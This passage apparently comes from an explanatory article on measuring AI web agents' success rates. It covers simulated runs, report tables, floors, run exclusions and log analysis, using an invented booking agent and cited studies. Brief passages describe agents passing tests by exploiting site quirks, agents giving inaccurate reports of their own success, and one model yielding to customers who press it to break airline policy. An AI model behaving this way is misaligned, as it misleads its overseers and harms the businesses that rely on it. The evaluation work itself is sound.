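Checking real runs is expensive, so a company may want to add simulated ones. It can use the same subtraction, with simulated results in place of the judge's verdicts. The company runs a small random set of requests on both the real sites and simulated copies, and many other requests on the copies alone. It then takes the average simulated result and subtracts the average difference between the paired runs (simulated minus real).

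Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025) tested this idea on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Their method, SureSim, used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional simulated ones. They measured how many real trials this saved over using real trials alone.

| Robot's control program | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
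|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General program, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows come from the same program and simulator. The simulator could predict that the fourth position was harder than the others. Once the researchers removed that position, the simulator could not predict which of the remaining trials would go better, and the extra simulations became useless.

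Simulation helps this calculation only if the differences between paired real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results are equally variable and have a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real results, so simulation helps only when r is above 0.5. With unlimited simulated runs, 200 paired runs would be as informative as about 333 real runs alone at a correlation of 0.7, but only about 143 at a correlation of 0.3. At the lower correlation, giving the simulation less weight would avoid the loss, but the gain would still be small.

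Simulated runs are useful if the agent tends to fail the same requests on the copies as on the real sites, even if its success rates differ. If it completes 80% of requests on the copies and 55% on the real sites, the paired runs show the 25-point difference and the calculation removes it. If the failures are unrelated, the simulated runs don't help, even when the two success rates are equal.

Good pairs are hard to make for web agents. For a flight booking, the copied site would need the same routes, dates and fares as the real site at the time of the run. Chance variation between runs also weakens the correlation. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem in the tomato experiment by averaging 100 simulated runs for each object, and a web tester could similarly repeat each simulated task. If the copies never block the agent, simulated runs can't reduce the uncertainty about how often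 real sites will, so the company has to measure that on live sites.

### A joint report

A company's report should list the 73% benchmark rate and the 57% estimated deployment rate separately, with enough information to interpret each. Readers can use the first to compare the agent with others and the second to judge what to expect in their own use.

The table shows a possible report for the invented agent. Before launch, the company would fill in the benchmark and projection columns. It took the expected mix from 200 requests to its human booking staff, and the blocking rate from 200 test sessions on sites that customers use. After a month of use, it would add the measured rate.

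| | Benchmark rate | Deployment rate (projection) | Deployment rate (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| 95% interval | ±4 points | ±6 points, if the assumptions hold | ±5 points |
| Agent version | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dates | August 3–7, 2026 | Benchmark: August 3–7; requests and sessions: July | September 1–30, 2026 |
| Reading and data-changing tasks | 80:20 | 50:50 | 50:50 |
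| Number of sites | 100 | The same 100 | 1,150 |
| Exclusions | Sites that block agents | None; blocked requests count as failures | None; blocked requests count as failures |
| Judge and its error | Two people, who agreed on 96% of runs | Same as benchmark | Language model: 24 wrong passes and 6 wrong failures in 200 checked runs; rate corrected |
| Runs per task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human help | None | None | Customer approves each payment |
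| Main assumptions | Tasks are independent | Success within each kind is the same as in the test; sites block 10% of both kinds | Checked runs are a random sample; people's verdicts are correct |

Whenever the company quotes the 56% figure, it should call it a projection. The margin of ±6 points combines the chance errors in the benchmark results, the request mix and the blocking rate. It doesn't cover the possibility that users' requests are harder than the benchmark's tasks, so the true rate could be well outside the interval.

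The interval for the benchmark rate also depends on what the rate is meant to describe. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions.

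For the booking agent, the margin of ±4 points applies to performance on similar tasks, not just the 500 in the benchmark. If half of the variation within each kind of task came from chance differences between runs, the margin for these exact 500 tasks would be ±2.6. Running each task five times would reduce that margin to ±1.2, but the margin for similar tasks would fall only to ±2.9, because the benchmark would still contain the same 500 tasks. Neither margin applies to the deployment rate, because users' requests are a different population.

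A version number alone may not identify what the company tested. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard record for each agent that a bank or insurer deploys. The record would identify the model, the surrounding software, the agent's tools and access rights, and the environment it runs in. For a web agent, it should also include the browser and whether the agent identifies itself to websites, because these can change how often sites block it.

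Their record also gives the source of each piece of information and how long the claims remain valid. It lists the changes that would void the claims or require a new test, such as a new model or additional access rights. The booking company could mark its 50:50 mix as "measured" if it came from a request log, or as "assumed" if a manager supplied it.

Published reports often omit such details. A table by Akkil and colleagues compares 11 reported results on WebVoyager and lists both the test location and the handling of CAPTCHAs as unknown for 8 of them. Arawjo cites earlier research which found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

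*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for robots and other physical equipment, identifies five quantities that reports on these systems rarely state: cost, variation between runs, the judge's error rate, whether the agent could inspect or query the judge, and how simulated results relate to real ones. All five would also be useful in a report on a web agent.

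### One score or several

Buyers often want one number to rank agents by. A deployment success rate can serve this purpose because its weights have a clear meaning as shares of users' requests. A score that combines success, speed and cost is harder to defend, since someone has to decide how many seconds are worth one percentage point of success.

Two agents with the same average success rate can perform differently on each type of request. Suppose a second booking agent completes 70% of reading requests and 55% of data-changing ones. With a 50:50 mix, both agents have a success rate of 62.5% before blocking. A customer who mostly makes reservations would be better off with the second agent, but couldn't tell that from the average.

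Hsu and colleagues reject a combined score. They would report success, consistency, rule compliance and other measures separately, and before the test they would set minimum acceptable results, which they call floors. An agent that fails a critical safety floor would not receive a profile, however high its average performance. Setting the floors in advance prevents a company from choosing ones that its agent has already passed.

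Floors can also reject good agents by chance. Suppose the company requires at least 50% success on data-changing tasks and tests 100 of them. An agent with a true success rate of 55% would fall below the floor about 13% of the time. If it had to pass five independent floors, each with the same chance of a false rejection, it would fail at least one about half the time. Adding floors therefore requires more test tasks to keep the overall chance of a false rejection from rising.

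A stricter approach requires each successful run to pass several checks. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, leave the original score unchanged and report beside it whether the result passes four checks:

- The benchmark's own grader gives the same verdict again.
- The answer came from work recorded in the run.
- The agent's report of its success is accurate.
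- Five repeated runs of the task give similar scores.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) passed all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42.2%) did. Even a correct result fails the checks if the researchers can't rerun its grader, or if the agent sometimes fails the same task. Multiplying a success rate by 22.6% would therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent succeeds. The checks are more useful for choosing which runs a person should inspect.

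A profile is most useful when some failures do much more harm than others. A deployment rate counts a search that finds nothing and a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day as one failure each. The booking company should report the rate of wrong purchases separately and set a maximum for it, whatever the agent's overall success rate. Researchers at Princeton University made a related argument in a comment on NIST's draft guidance for benchmark evaluations, calling accuracy necessary but insufficient.

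### Which failures count

Testers disagree about how to treat runs that fail because of infrastructure problems, such as a lost connection or a crashed test computer. Sediqin and colleagues exclude these runs when they measure an agent's consistency, so that the result reflects the agent and not the equipment. Akkil and colleagues apply the same principle in their retry rule, but they count bugs in the agent's own software against the agent.

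The choice can change the score. The booking agent's 73% comes from 365 successes in 500 runs. If the test computer lost its connection in 20 of the failed runs, excluding those 20 would raise the score to 365 out of 480, or 76%.

Excluding such faults makes sense for a benchmark rate, because a buyer comparing two agents doesn't care which laboratory had the worse connection. But a deployment rate should count every failure the user experiences, whatever its cause. A company shouldn't add the laboratory's 20 failures to its projection, since its own servers may be more or less reliable. If its servers fail during 1% of requests, the company can multiply the projection by 0.99, which lowers it from 56.25% to 55.7%.

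The line between an outside fault and an agent's mistake isn't always clear. A browser may crash because the agent opened 50 tabs, and a site may block the agent because it sent too many requests. A developer who classifies these runs after seeing the results has an incentive to blame the infrastructure. The tester should therefore write the rule for excluding runs before the test, apply it to successful and failed runs alike, and publish the number of excluded runs so that readers can recalculate the score with those runs counted as failures.

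### What published logs add

Even a detailed table doesn't show how the agent reached its results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also examine logs of what the agent received, what it did and how the grader scored it.

They support this with the airline tasks of τ-bench, many of which are faulty. Using logs from 13 models, the researchers identified 25 of the 50 tasks to exclude, and excluding them raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The excluded tasks therefore had an average pass^5 of about 1.6%, as expected if most were nearly impossible to pass. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every model failed, so they may have missed faults that make a task too easy. Correcting those faults would lower the scores.

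Evaluators can also use logs to find failures that matter in deployment but rarely affect a benchmark score. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, for example by giving an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline with persistent customers would have good reason to prefer the Gemini model. Evaluators could similarly use a web agent's logs to count how often it accepts travel insurance that the customer did not request.

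Kirgis and colleagues argue that even better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Once a booking is complete, only the outcome matters to the user, but logs help predict whether future bookings will succeed, since an agent that passed by exploiting a quirk of the test site may fail elsewhere. Reading long logs usually requires a language model, which also makes mistakes, so the researchers recommend comparing the model's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions.

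Results for each task let a buyer replace the company's task mix with its own, even without opening a full log. If 80% of a buyer's requests change data, the booking agent's rate before blocking is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45% = 52%. The buyer couldn't calculate this from the 73% alone.

Publishing benchmark logs can reveal answers to the developers of future agents, and publishing field logs may expose customers' names, travel plans and payment details. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying information and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The booking company could publish its results for each benchmark task and let an outside reviewer read the 200 human-checked field runs under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer counted 100 successes in those runs instead of the 112 counted by the company's checkers, the deployment rate would fall from 57% to 51%.
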